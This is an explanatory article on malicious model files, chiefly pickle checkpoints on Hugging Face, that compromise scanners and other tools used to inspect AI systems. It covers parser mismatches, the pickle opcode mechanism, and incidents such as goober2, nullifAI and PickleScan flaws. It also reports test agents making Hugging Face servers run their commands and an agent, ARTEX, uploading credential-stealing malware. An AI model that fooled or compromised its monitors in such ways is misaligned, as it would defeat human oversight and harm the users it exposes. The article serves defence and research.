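# Malicious files that attack the tools used to inspect AI models and their outputs

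## How reading a file can run its author's code

A malicious file makes the software that opens it act for the file's author. The software may run the author's commands or hand over data from the machine it runs on, while the person who opened the file sees nothing unusual. Computer security has dealt with such files for decades, mostly as email attachments and downloads. They matter for AI safety because checking an AI system usually means opening files, and the author of those files may be an adversary, either a stranger who uploaded a model to a public site or the AI system itself. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that OpenAI was testing wrote datasets and uploaded them to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub (a site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets). The datasets made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands.

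Suppose a company has an AI agent work on a small image classifier for a week, but does not trust the agent. The agent returns three files: a checkpoint, which holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and sometimes other objects; a notebook, which mixes text, code and the charts that the code drew; and a PDF that summarises the results. The company wants to know whether the classifier has a hidden flaw and whether the agent's account of its work is true, so it appoints a monitor, which is a person, a program or another AI model that checks an AI system's files or behaviour and reports a verdict.

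These files are stored as bytes, so the monitor can examine them only through an inspection tool, meaning any software that opens, scans, converts, previews or tests a file. The tool contains a parser, which reads the bytes and turns them into structured data, such as the PDF's pages and fonts or the notebook's cells of text and code. The checkpoint also needs a loader, which reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory so that it can be used.

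Programmers call this rebuilding deserialization. The reverse step, turning objects in memory into bytes for storage, is serialization. For pickle, Python's built-in format, the language's documentation calls the two steps "unpickling" and "pickling". MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has a separate entry for the dangerous case, in which a program deserializes untrusted data without making sure that the result will be valid.

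A programmer can read a stranger's source code before using it, but people mostly share models as files that a framework (a library for building and running models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) loads without anyone inspecting them as source code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) draws this contrast. How much the loader does depends on the file's format. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) sorted the formats of five widely used frameworks. Some formats store only weights, so the user must supply the model's definition separately. Others store everything, so a single call restores the whole model. This is convenient, but it means the file's contents determine much more of what the loader does.

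### Three causes

Some formats carry instructions by design. A checkpoint in the pickle format, for example, is a short program that the loader runs. Pickle is meant to store almost any Python object, and rebuilding an object may require calling functions, so the file lists the calls. Python's documentation warns that the pickle module is not secure and tells users to unpickle only data they trust.

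In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) call formats of this kind code-based and distinguish them from data-based formats, which confine a file's contents to a fixed scheme. The distinction is useful but not firm. The framework Keras saves a model as a ZIP archive built around a text file in JSON, a data format. Yet that text may describe a "Lambda layer", a piece of the model that wraps arbitrary Python code, and Keras relies on a setting called safe mode to refuse it. Digregorio and colleagues examined tools that are supposed to load a complete model securely and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. Two of them became the first CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities) against Keras's safe mode. Data in any format becomes dangerous when the loader treats some of it as a request to call code.

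Other files do harm because they refer to things outside themselves, such as a path on the disk, a web address or the name of a code module. For example, a dataset file can give a location on the reader's own machine as the source of its values, and the loader will open that location and return whatever is there as data. Such references have legitimate uses, such as spreading a large dataset over many files or fetching a document's images from elsewhere. But the loader follows them with the reader's permissions, even though the file's author may have none. Security engineers call it path traversal when a file name or reference makes a program read or write outside the folder it was meant to use. In August 2026, the developers of ClamAV (2026), a free virus scanner that Hugging Face runs on every upload, adopted a fix for names inside archives that could make the scanner unpack files outside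 its temporary folder on Windows.

A file can also exploit a bug in the parser that reads it. A parser may set aside too little memory for an object in a PDF, then overwrite the neighbouring memory when it writes the object. That memory sometimes holds values that determine what the program does next, so an attacker who chooses the surplus bytes carefully can occasionally make the program run his own commands. More often the program just crashes. Using a format that contains no instructions or outside references doesn't prevent this, because the weakness is in the parser. In July 2026, ClamAV's developers fixed a bug of this kind that had been in every version since 2004. It was in the code that unpacks a certain kind of compressed Windows program.

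These causes need different repairs. Bugs can be patched. When a format is designed to carry instructions, no patch can remove them, so defenders switch to another format or use a restricted loader, which rebuilds only approved kinds of object and refuses everything else. For outside references, the program needs to check where each one leads before following it. A single file can combine causes. For example, it can reference a code module on a remote server, and the loader brings in the author's instructions when it fetches and imports that module.

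### Parser mismatch

Before loading an unfamiliar checkpoint, a careful monitor runs a scanner, a tool that searches the file for signs of malicious code. This precaution depends on the scanner and the loader reading the same contents from the file.

A simple format for model files might put a name and a value on each line but not specify what happens when a name appears twice. If the scanner keeps the first value and the loader keeps the last, an attacker can write a line called "setup" with a harmless value and, further down, a second "setup" line with a malicious one. The scanner checks the harmless value and reports that the file is clean, and the loader then acts on the malicious value. Both programs follow the format's rules, and tests of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

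This is a parser mismatch, in which two programs read the same file differently, so one checks something other than what the other loads. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* defines the weakness more broadly, as one product acting incorrectly because it is wrong about another's state. According to the University of Bamberg's *CWE-436*, a copy of the same entry, the problem generally occurs in firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that allow or block traffic based on how they expect another program to behave. A model-file scanner is also such an intermediary, since it approves or rejects a file based on how it expects the loading program to read it.

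*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 programs that read ZIP archives, written in 19 programming languages, and found that almost every pair could interpret the same archive differently. The researchers blame a loosely written specification, and they used these differences to slip files past email security gateways and to spoof the content of office documents. The ZIP format matters beyond archives because office documents and Keras models are also ZIP files.

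Pickle has no specification. The standard release of Python contains three separate parsers for it. Two load files, one written in Python and a faster one in C, and the third lists a file's instructions without running them. Scanners rely on the third, while users load files with one of the other two. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes a program that generates valid pickle files at random, gives each to all three parsers, and records any difference in the errors they raise or the contents of their internal storage. The method needs no definition of correct behaviour because any disagreement counts as a finding. It found 14 disagreements, four of which could get a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face. The Python developers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared. The number of remaining disagreements is unknown, because random testing cannot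 prove their absence and the search excluded malformed files.

A mismatch between the scanner and the framework can also arise before either one interprets any instructions. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the framework first locates the pickle data inside the model file, often within an archive or a compressed wrapper, then interprets it, and then assembles the model from the resulting objects. A scanner that looks for the data in a different place may never reach the dangerous part.

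A mismatch is harmless on its own. The file still needs instructions, an outside reference or a bug to do damage, but the mismatch lets it get past the check that should have caught it.

### What can happen to the monitor

The monitor may end up with a false "clean" verdict, no verdict because the tool crashed or hung, or a tool under an attacker's control. The outcome depends as much on the inspection tool as on the file. Qin and colleagues wrote two attack files and ran three scanners on each. ModelScan finished and reported nothing, Fickling failed to complete either scan because of a bug in its parser, and PickleScan flagged both files.

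When an inspection tool wrongly reports a malicious file as clean, the tool is unharmed, but whoever loads the file next is exposed to the attack. This may be worse than no inspection, because a user who would have hesitated to load an unchecked checkpoint now has a reason to trust it.

When a scanner returns no verdict, anyone monitoring it can at least notice. This can happen without a crash. In November 2026 ClamAV's developers fixed a flaw that let a Windows help file with a circular directory keep the scanner in an endless loop. If an organisation holds back files without a verdict, the attacker has only caused a nuisance, but if it lets them through, crashing the scanner works as well as fooling it. Qin and colleagues examined popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found 10,125 files that might contain pickle data. Of these, 1,266 had no valid scan result, and 685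 of the 1,266 did turn out to need pickle. The most popular of the 685 belonged to IBM's Granite models and had 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, so nobody seems to have exploited the gap in this sample, but people downloaded the files despite the missing verdicts.

In the worst case, the file compromises the monitor through remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's commands run on someone else's machine, in this case the one meant to check the file. A bug that usually causes a crash can sometimes be exploited to do this. *CVE-2025-20260*, an entry in the Debian operating system's security tracker, describes a flaw in how ClamAV handles PDFs. A crafted document would probably stop the scanning process, and running code through the same flaw was possible though unproven.

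Inspection tools are attractive targets because of the access they have and the decisions that depend on them. They often hold credentials, such as the keys needed to fetch models from private storage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the July intruder went from one data-processing worker to the company's cloud and cluster credentials. A tool that serves a whole organisation or a public hub also reads files from many parties, so one malicious upload may expose everyone else's files. Other people also act on the tool's verdicts. An attacker who controls the tool can decide the verdict on every file it checks, rather than just getting one file wrongly marked "clean", and can have honest work rejected as well as bad work approved.

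This last danger predates the present wave of AI. Cellebrite sells software that police forces and others use to extract and browse the contents of phones. The software must therefore parse files from any app a suspect has installed. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), by the creator of the messaging app Signal, described how one specially formatted file on a scanned phone could run code on the examiner's computer. That code could then alter the phone's report and every earlier and later report on the machine, without leaving a trace in timestamps or checksums. Signal was not a neutral party, because Cellebrite had just advertised that it could extract Signal messages, and the published video showed only a harmless message box. Still, once an attacker's code runs on the computer that holds the reports, changing them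 takes little more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) pointed out that such tools are meant to compile evidence that courts can rely on, and that they fail at this if the evidence itself can alter their reports.

### How this differs from prompt injection

A file attack differs from prompt injection, in which text persuades an AI reader to do what the text's author wants. In a prompt injection, the agent's PDF might contain a sentence telling the reviewing model to approve the work. The parser extracts that sentence correctly, and the failure is in how the model responds. In a file attack, the software fails before any model reads the content, so the file would do the same harm if the monitor were a person or a ten-line script. The defences overlap little, because training a model to resist persuasion doesn't fix a memory error in a PDF parser, and a parser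 without bugs would still pass a persuasive sentence to the model.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examines a borderline case, office documents whose visible text differs from the text that an extraction program feeds to a language model. This is a parser mismatch in which the second reader is an AI. An attacker could use it to show one text to a human reviewer and an injected instruction to the AI. Earlier work on PDFs, which the paper cites, found that exposure depended mainly on how the text reached the model, and much less on which model it was.

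DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, could be exposed to both attacks in a single run. It works out what a pickle file would do without carrying out the dangerous steps, then passes those steps to a language model, which judges whether they are malicious. A file could break the tracing code, which would be an attack of the kind described above. The steps can also include strings that the file's author wrote, and these could use prompt injection to make the language model judge the steps harmless.

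## Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face

The program in a pickle file runs on a very simple machine that comes with Python, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. It reads the file's instructions, or opcodes, in order and keeps its working values on a stack, where the last value added is the first removed. Most opcodes push a plain value, such as a number or text, onto the stack or combine several values into a list. A few import a Python function by name, and a few others call what the file has imported. At the STOP opcode, the machine returns the value on top of the stack, which the program that opened the file treats as the loaded object.

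The pickle below calls `print`, the Python function that writes text on the screen. The table leaves out some bookkeeping opcodes that real files have.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top value last) |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "builtins", the name of a module | "builtins" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "print" | "builtins", "print" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names off, imports the function they identify and pushes it | the function `print` |
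| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "hello" | the function `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a one-item list of arguments | the function `print`, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the arguments and the function, calls the function and pushes its result | None |
| STOP | Returns the top value | empty |

The sixth step prints "hello" on the screen, before the machine has returned anything. The caller then receives None, Python's empty value, which is what `print` returns. REDUCE can call any function that Python can import in the same way, including `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. A pickle that calls `os.system` runs its author's commands with the permissions of whoever loads it.

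In a legitimate file, such calls often come from a method named `__reduce__`, which a programmer can add to a class. The method returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it writes both into the file, and when it loads the file, it calls the function to recreate the object. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, the function reads a model's weights from disk. An attacker makes `__reduce__` return a different function.

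A pickle file can run a malicious call and still load a working model. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) re-saved model files from popular Hugging Face repositories on their own machines, adding one call that wrote "HACKED" to a file. They put the call before the genuine model, so the model was on top of the stack when the pickle machine reached STOP. The added call ran in 8,190 of the 8,604 pickle-based files they tried. Most of the failures happened because missing software libraries stopped the model from loading.

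Python's `pickletools` disassembler lists a file's instructions without running them. For the example, it would list the import of `print`, the text "hello" and the call. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) starts its analysis of suspicious models with such a listing, then uses Fickling, an open-source tool from the security company Trail of Bits, to turn the instructions into something closer to Python source. In one model, this exposed an entire script that the file passed to a function for running Python code.

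The listing can show a number instead of a function's name. Some opcodes import a function by its number in a registry that Python keeps in memory, and Qin and colleagues found that earlier opcodes in the same file can change what the number refers to. Even with a complete listing, the reader has to judge whether a call is harmful. Hugging Face labels `getattr`, a function that fetches part of an object by name, as unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues looked at the arguments in 3,775 uses of it in model files and found no malicious use.

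### Where the pickle sits in a PyTorch checkpoint

People rarely share a model as a bare pickle file. A PyTorch checkpoint, with an extension such as .pt, .pth or .bin, is normally a ZIP archive in which data.pkl holds the opcodes and separate files hold the raw numbers that make up the weights. When a user calls `torch.load`, PyTorch runs the opcodes in data.pkl. For each array of weights, the opcodes call a PyTorch function that attaches the stored numbers to an array of the right shape. Because even a harmless checkpoint imports and calls functions, a monitor can't treat the presence of REDUCE, the opcode that calls them, as a sign of malice.

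A model file's extension doesn't determine its contents. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a .bin file may be a ZIP archive containing a pickle, a bare pickle, or an archive in TorchScript, a format for running PyTorch models without Python. PyTorch also still opens an older TAR-based layout. Joblib and Dill, two other Python formats for saving models, extend pickle, and NumPy array files can also contain pickled objects.

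### The goober2 model

In early 2024, a new user named baller423 uploaded a PyTorch model, goober2, to Hugging Face. The security company JFrog, which was scanning new uploads several times a day, flagged the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports what its researchers found when they analyzed the pickle with Fickling. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) covered the discovery that February.

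The pickle contained a Python script that ran when the file was loaded. The script checked the operating system, connected to a fixed internet address, and started a command line (PowerShell on Windows, an ordinary shell elsewhere) linked to that connection. This is called a reverse shell. The victim's machine makes the outgoing connection, which firewalls often permit, and whoever is at the other end can run commands on the victim's machine. On Linux and macOS, the script ran in a background thread, so loading could continue as usual.

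To find out what the uploader wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy machine made to look like a worthwhile target. The researchers put it on an external server isolated from sensitive networks, added fake credentials and the applications a data scientist would use, and recorded every command. The reverse shell connected to the attacker's server for about a day, but nobody sent a command before the connection dropped. The test confirmed that the back door worked but gave no evidence of what anyone meant to do with it. By the time of the test, goober2 was no longer on Hugging Face, and it is unclear from JFrog's report whether the honeypot loaded that model or one of several later copies.

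Nobody has established who baller423 was. The address in goober2 belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes, and JFrog took this as possible evidence that researchers had uploaded the model. The evidence is weak because an address shows where the receiving machine was, not who controlled it. The news item *Some Models Pose Security Risk* also names KREONET as the apparent origin of many other flagged models, but JFrog's report connects the network only to goober2.

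The later copies came from a user named star23. They contained the same code with different addresses, and at least one had a notice on its page warning people not to download it. Zhao and colleagues examined ten models from star23, traced their addresses to Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and suspected that the uploader was hiding behind proxy servers. Names such as baller10 and baller13 suggest a connection with baller423 but don't prove one. JFrog thought that whoever made the models might be researchers or AI practitioners, but criticised them anyway because security researchers are not supposed to publish working exploits that connect to a real address. Several users complained to Hugging Face about another of star23's models, which the site then blocked. JFrog took the complaints as a sign that these users had been victims, though it describes no damage to their machines.

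### How many malicious models there are

JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95 percent were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. JFrog said it excluded false positives and counted only files with "real, harmful payloads", but the same report attributes most of the "malicious" payloads to researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people who earn rewards by reporting flaws) who wanted to show that they could run code. One model opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded another, which Hugging Face's scanner missed. The figure of 100 is therefore best read as a count of files that run unexpected code. The report doesn't separate attacks from demonstrations or give the number of models JFrog scanned.

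Three research teams have published both numbers. Casey and colleagues loaded each file in a container, recorded its calls to Python and the operating system, and searched the records for signs such as network connections and new processes. They then read the suspicious records by hand. Zhao and colleagues analysed files without loading them. Their tool, MalHug, ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. It extracted suspicious code and checked, for example, whether private information could flow into a function that sends data out. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads each file and also runs the model on made-up input, because some payloads run only when somebody uses the model. It links each request to the operating system to the step that caused it.

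| Survey | Examined on Hugging Face | Judged malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 | about 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues, to July 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 | about 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | about 1 in 2,100 |

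Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other model hubs, and found nothing malicious. On Hugging Face, pickle and related formats account for 76 of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found (the other 15 used Keras Lambda layers) and all 41 from Ali and Case's first scan.

The rates measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Zhao and colleagues' total includes 133,058 repositories that contain only a description and a settings file, with no model. Their scan also looked mostly at models that had been public for some time, so it would have missed anything that Hugging Face or the uploader had already removed. Ali and Case scanned recent uploads, but their count is probably too low as well. They ran other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked all 565 resulting alarms by hand, which confirmed eight malicious models, of which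 ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

Readers also can't add the 2024 counts together. Nine of Casey and colleagues' 14 files contained the same reverse-shell script with different addresses, and it matches the script from star23's baller10 that Zhao and colleagues reproduce. A single uploader, or a few people copying from one another, may account for many of the reverse shells in both surveys.

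### Demonstrations and attacks

Casey and colleagues' other five files look like tests. Three opened a web browser and displayed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". Two of the browser files contained a comment about being "extra sneaky". Zhao and colleagues likewise concluded, after reading the code, that some of their finds were researchers' experiments. They illustrate how they take a pickle apart with MustEr/gpt2-elite, a model from the account that JFrog's team used to upload its demonstration. Ali and Case use the term "real-world malware" for only two of their first 41 models and two of the next 105, under 3 percent of the total. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about the JFrog scanner the site now runs, makes the milder point that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

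These judgements are partly guesses about intent, which can be unreliable. star23's models had a warning on their page, as an honest researcher's would, but they contained a working reverse shell. If an automated monitor loads such a file, the shell opens regardless of the warning or the uploader's intent. The higher counts are therefore the relevant ones for anyone deciding whether to load unknown checkpoints, though these surveys found only a handful of criminals using pickle files.

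The few serious cases were more carefully disguised. On 27 March 2026 somebody uploaded a file labelled as a version of the language model Qwen2. The weights should have been around 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes and contained a single call that opened a reverse shell. It used PyTorch's old TAR layout, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it in its first three days. The advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* places the receiving server in Amazon's Singapore network. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of Ali and Case's report. A second upload imitated the small add-on files used to adapt image and language models. It collected the machine's user names, system details and environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) and sent them out over an encrypted web connection.

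Two more malicious models turned up during the summer. One was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small text model, and started a command shell when loaded. The other was disguised as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes other PyTorch files on Hugging Face with back doors that run system commands when someone loads the files.

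The number of people these files harmed is unclear. The fake Qwen2 model had 108 downloads in three days, and the fake MiniLM had 126 within an hour of its upload. Hardly anyone would find an unknown model that quickly by browsing, so many of those downloads were probably automatic, made by mirrors and scanners like the ones in these studies. The malicious code also doesn't run until someone loads the downloaded file.

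In November 2026, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model containing credential-stealing files to Hugging Face. Two of the files were pickles, and the repository also contained the same code elsewhere. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's published account of the case. The uploader was ARTEX, an agent for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test ran the code on the machine that had built it. The code posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could read them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim and couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

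Attackers have begun to try formats other than pickle. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories and finding five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models locally.

### How common pickle still is

Any pickle checkpoint could carry such a call, so exposure depends on how many people still publish and load them. In July 2024 Zhao and colleagues found that pickle-based files made up more than 55 percent of the models they examined. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 percent of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Those repositories had over 2.1 billion downloads a month between them. Most of the downloads were from repositories that also offered the same kind of model in safetensors, a format that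 stores only weights, so many users may never have loaded the pickle. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

The latest figures, from Qin and colleagues in October 2026, are much lower. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Part of the drop from 44.9 percent is because Kellas and colleagues included older repositories. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle files by their extensions, while Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and tested the files that had none. Still, a gap this large suggests that people who publish popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle. Older models remain online, and a monitor that works with them will encounter pickle in far more than 9.3 percent of cases.

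The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the remaining 685 had no valid scan result. The files came from large organisations as well as hobbyists. The most popular "safe" file belonged to OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the most popular "caution" file belonged to NVIDIA and had 1.5 million. These numbers are not counts of attacks, and Qin and colleagues treat even the 21 "unsafe" files as false alarms in their evaluation.

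The "caution" label covers a third of the files that have a scan result, and it leaves the decision to the user. Kellas and colleagues checked one such file, a model from the language-processing library Flair that picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face warned that some of its imports were suspicious. The researchers went through the model's operations by hand, read Flair's source code to see whether the library had a reason for each one, and found that the model was harmless.

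## PickleScan and the damaged pickle files of 2025

Hugging Face labels files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe" using static scanning, which means examining a file without loading it. The site uses PickleScan, a free program that anyone can run on their own machine. Dynamic scanning instead loads the file and records what happens.

A static scanner first finds the pickle streams in a file. A stream is a continuous run of pickle instructions, and a checkpoint may hold several in an archive. The scanner then lists the functions each stream imports and compares their names with lists of forbidden or approved ones. The names are informative because a pickle can refer to a function but can't contain one, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. To run their own code, attackers must therefore import something already on the victim's machine, such as `eval`, a Python function that runs text as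 code. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, PickleScan's page on the Python package index PyPI, gives the example of a model called "totally-harmless-model". PickleScan finds an import of `eval` in it and reports one infected file.

### Forbidden and approved names

ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes it as the first model scanner to cover several file formats. According to an older release page on PyPI, the scanner reads a file's bytes as if they were text, looks for signatures of unsafe code and ranks each finding from low to critical. Fickling uses an allowlist of approved functions and treats everything else as unsafe. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. It labels a forbidden import dangerous, an approved one harmless and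 any other import "suspicious".

A denylist is complete only if its maintainers know every function, in any Python library, that could help an attacker run code. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that this is impossible in practice. Hugging Face doesn't actively audit Python packages and maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis.

An allowlist is more manageable because popular models mostly import the same few functions. Trail of Bits went through the imports of 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and approved only functions that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. In the company's own test, Fickling with this list caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the harmless ones. The engineers had made the malicious files by inserting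 payloads into clean ones, so the perfect detection rate applies only to the techniques they chose. An allowlist also raises a false alarm whenever a harmless model needs a function that nobody has approved yet.

Both kinds of list identify a function only by its name, which often isn't enough to tell whether its use is safe. Models based on YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, use `getattr` to fetch the part of the network that detects objects. An attacker can use the same function to reach something dangerous. In their survey, Qin and colleagues found 21 models that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe". Most were YOLO models of this kind, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling each flagged all 21.

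The same researchers ran PickleScan on 706 harmless models, and it falsely flagged 177 of them. The sample was not random, since it consisted of those 21 models and the 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Even among the 685, PickleScan falsely flagged 22.8 percent of the files it managed to scan.

### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face contained a reverse shell and that PickleScan had not marked them as unsafe. The company named the technique nullifAI.

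The uploader had compressed the models in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why PickleScan missed them. But `torch.load` couldn't open a 7z file either, so a victim would have had to unpack it first. Unusually, the models also didn't imitate a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an attack on real users.

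The second, more worrying feature was that the pickle files inside were damaged. The code that opened a reverse shell came at the start, and the instructions became invalid shortly after it. At that time, PickleScan searched a pickle for dangerous functions only after checking that it was valid. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first, so it has already opened the shell by the time it reaches the damage and stops with an error.

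ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless files of its own. The first was a valid pickle that created a text file when loaded, and the second was a damaged copy. PickleScan warned about the valid pickle. On the damaged one, it displayed an error and didn't report the dangerous function. Python also gave an error when it loaded the damaged pickle, but by then it had already created the text file.

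This parser mismatch is unusual because both the scanner and the loader detected that the file was broken. PickleScan ignored the part before the break, but Python had already run it. A scanner that processes the file in the same order as Python, reporting each dangerous import as it reads it, doesn't have this problem.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickle files. Version 0.0.20 of PickleScan added support for 7z files (Safety, *Picklescan*) and was released on 12 February (piwheels, *picklescan*).

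When PickleScan finishes, it returns an exit code of 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed. An automated monitor can use this code to tell a failed scan from a clean one, and it should hold back files with code 2 as well as those with code 1.

### The flaws fixed in version 0.0.31

On 29 June 2025 JFrog reported three more flaws to PickleScan's maintainers and rated each 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives 2 September as the date of the fix, and piwheels lists the corrected version, 0.0.31, under 8 September. JFrog published its advisory on 2 December.

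Two of the flaws were parser mismatches. In the first, PickleScan used a file's name to determine how to read it, even when the contents were of another kind, so the scan failed on files that PyTorch loaded normally. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version up to 0.0.30 as affected. In the second, a fault in a ZIP archive stopped PickleScan but not PyTorch. NVD's *CVE-2025-10156* classes this as improper handling of exceptional conditions, which would also fairly describe the nullifAI problem. The third flaw, CVE-2025-10157, was a gap in the denylist. PickleScan read the import correctly but gave the milder label "suspicious" to a name closely related to a forbidden one.

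PickleScan's maintainers had dealt with such mismatches before. On 6 March 2025 they released a fix for dangerous imports that the scanner missed in files with unusual extensions. Three days later they fixed two bugs in which malformed ZIP archives crashed PickleScan but not PyTorch. They can fix each mismatch once somebody reports it, but others may remain as long as PickleScan and PyTorch read archives with different code. PickleScan had 16 releases in 2025, so a monitor that installed it in January and never updated it would have missed many fixes. Researchers also keep building malicious test files that current scanners fail to flag, as Trail of Bits and Kellas et al. both did in 2025.

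### How DITTO judges a call by its context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, starts an ordinary load in the framework and intercepts each pickle stream just before Python would run it. Because DITTO has no archive-reading code of its own, which could read a file differently from PyTorch's, it analyses the same streams that a real load would use, provided that the user or DITTO has picked the right loading function. However, the framework's unpacking code still handles the untrusted file, so a bug there would endanger DITTO too.

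DITTO then emulates the pickle machine. It carries out routine instructions, such as those that build a list. If an import, a call or a change to an existing object might be dangerous, DITTO creates a placeholder instead of executing it, and records what the instruction would have done and with which values. Later instructions can use the placeholder as if it were the real result. The finished record shows where each suspicious value came from and what the file would have done with it.

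A full record averages 2,995 steps, most of which only rebuild the model. DITTO works backwards from each sensitive step and keeps only the steps that led to it, which leaves 404 on average. A language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default) reads these and judges whether they look like normal loading or an attack. For one malicious model, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, which showed that the file imported `eval` and called it on a string of code. For a YOLO model, the language model judged the file harmless because `getattr` fetched a detection method and no file or network access followed. Trimming the records improves accuracy as well as speed. When the researchers supplied the full records instead, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

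They tested DITTO and the three older scanners on PickleBench, a collection they assembled of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The percentages below exclude models that a scanner failed to scan.

| Scanner | Models scanned, out of 1,051 | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | F1 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
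| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The published rates imply that ModelScan flagged 113 models, of which 76 were malicious, so its precision was 67 percent. It scanned 83 malicious models and missed seven, for a recall of 92 percent. These give an F1 of 0.776. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a scanner that passed every file would classify 91 percent of PickleBench correctly but have an F1 of 0.

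F1 as calculated here excludes failed scans, and ModelScan returned no result for 218 models, including nine of the malicious ones. F1 also depends on how common malicious files are. About one model in 11 on PickleBench is malicious, whereas Ali and Case's survey of Hugging Face uploads found about one in 2,100. At that rate, a scanner with DITTO's accuracy would raise about 15 false alarms for every malicious file it caught, few enough for a person to check, while one with PickleScan's accuracy would raise about 600.

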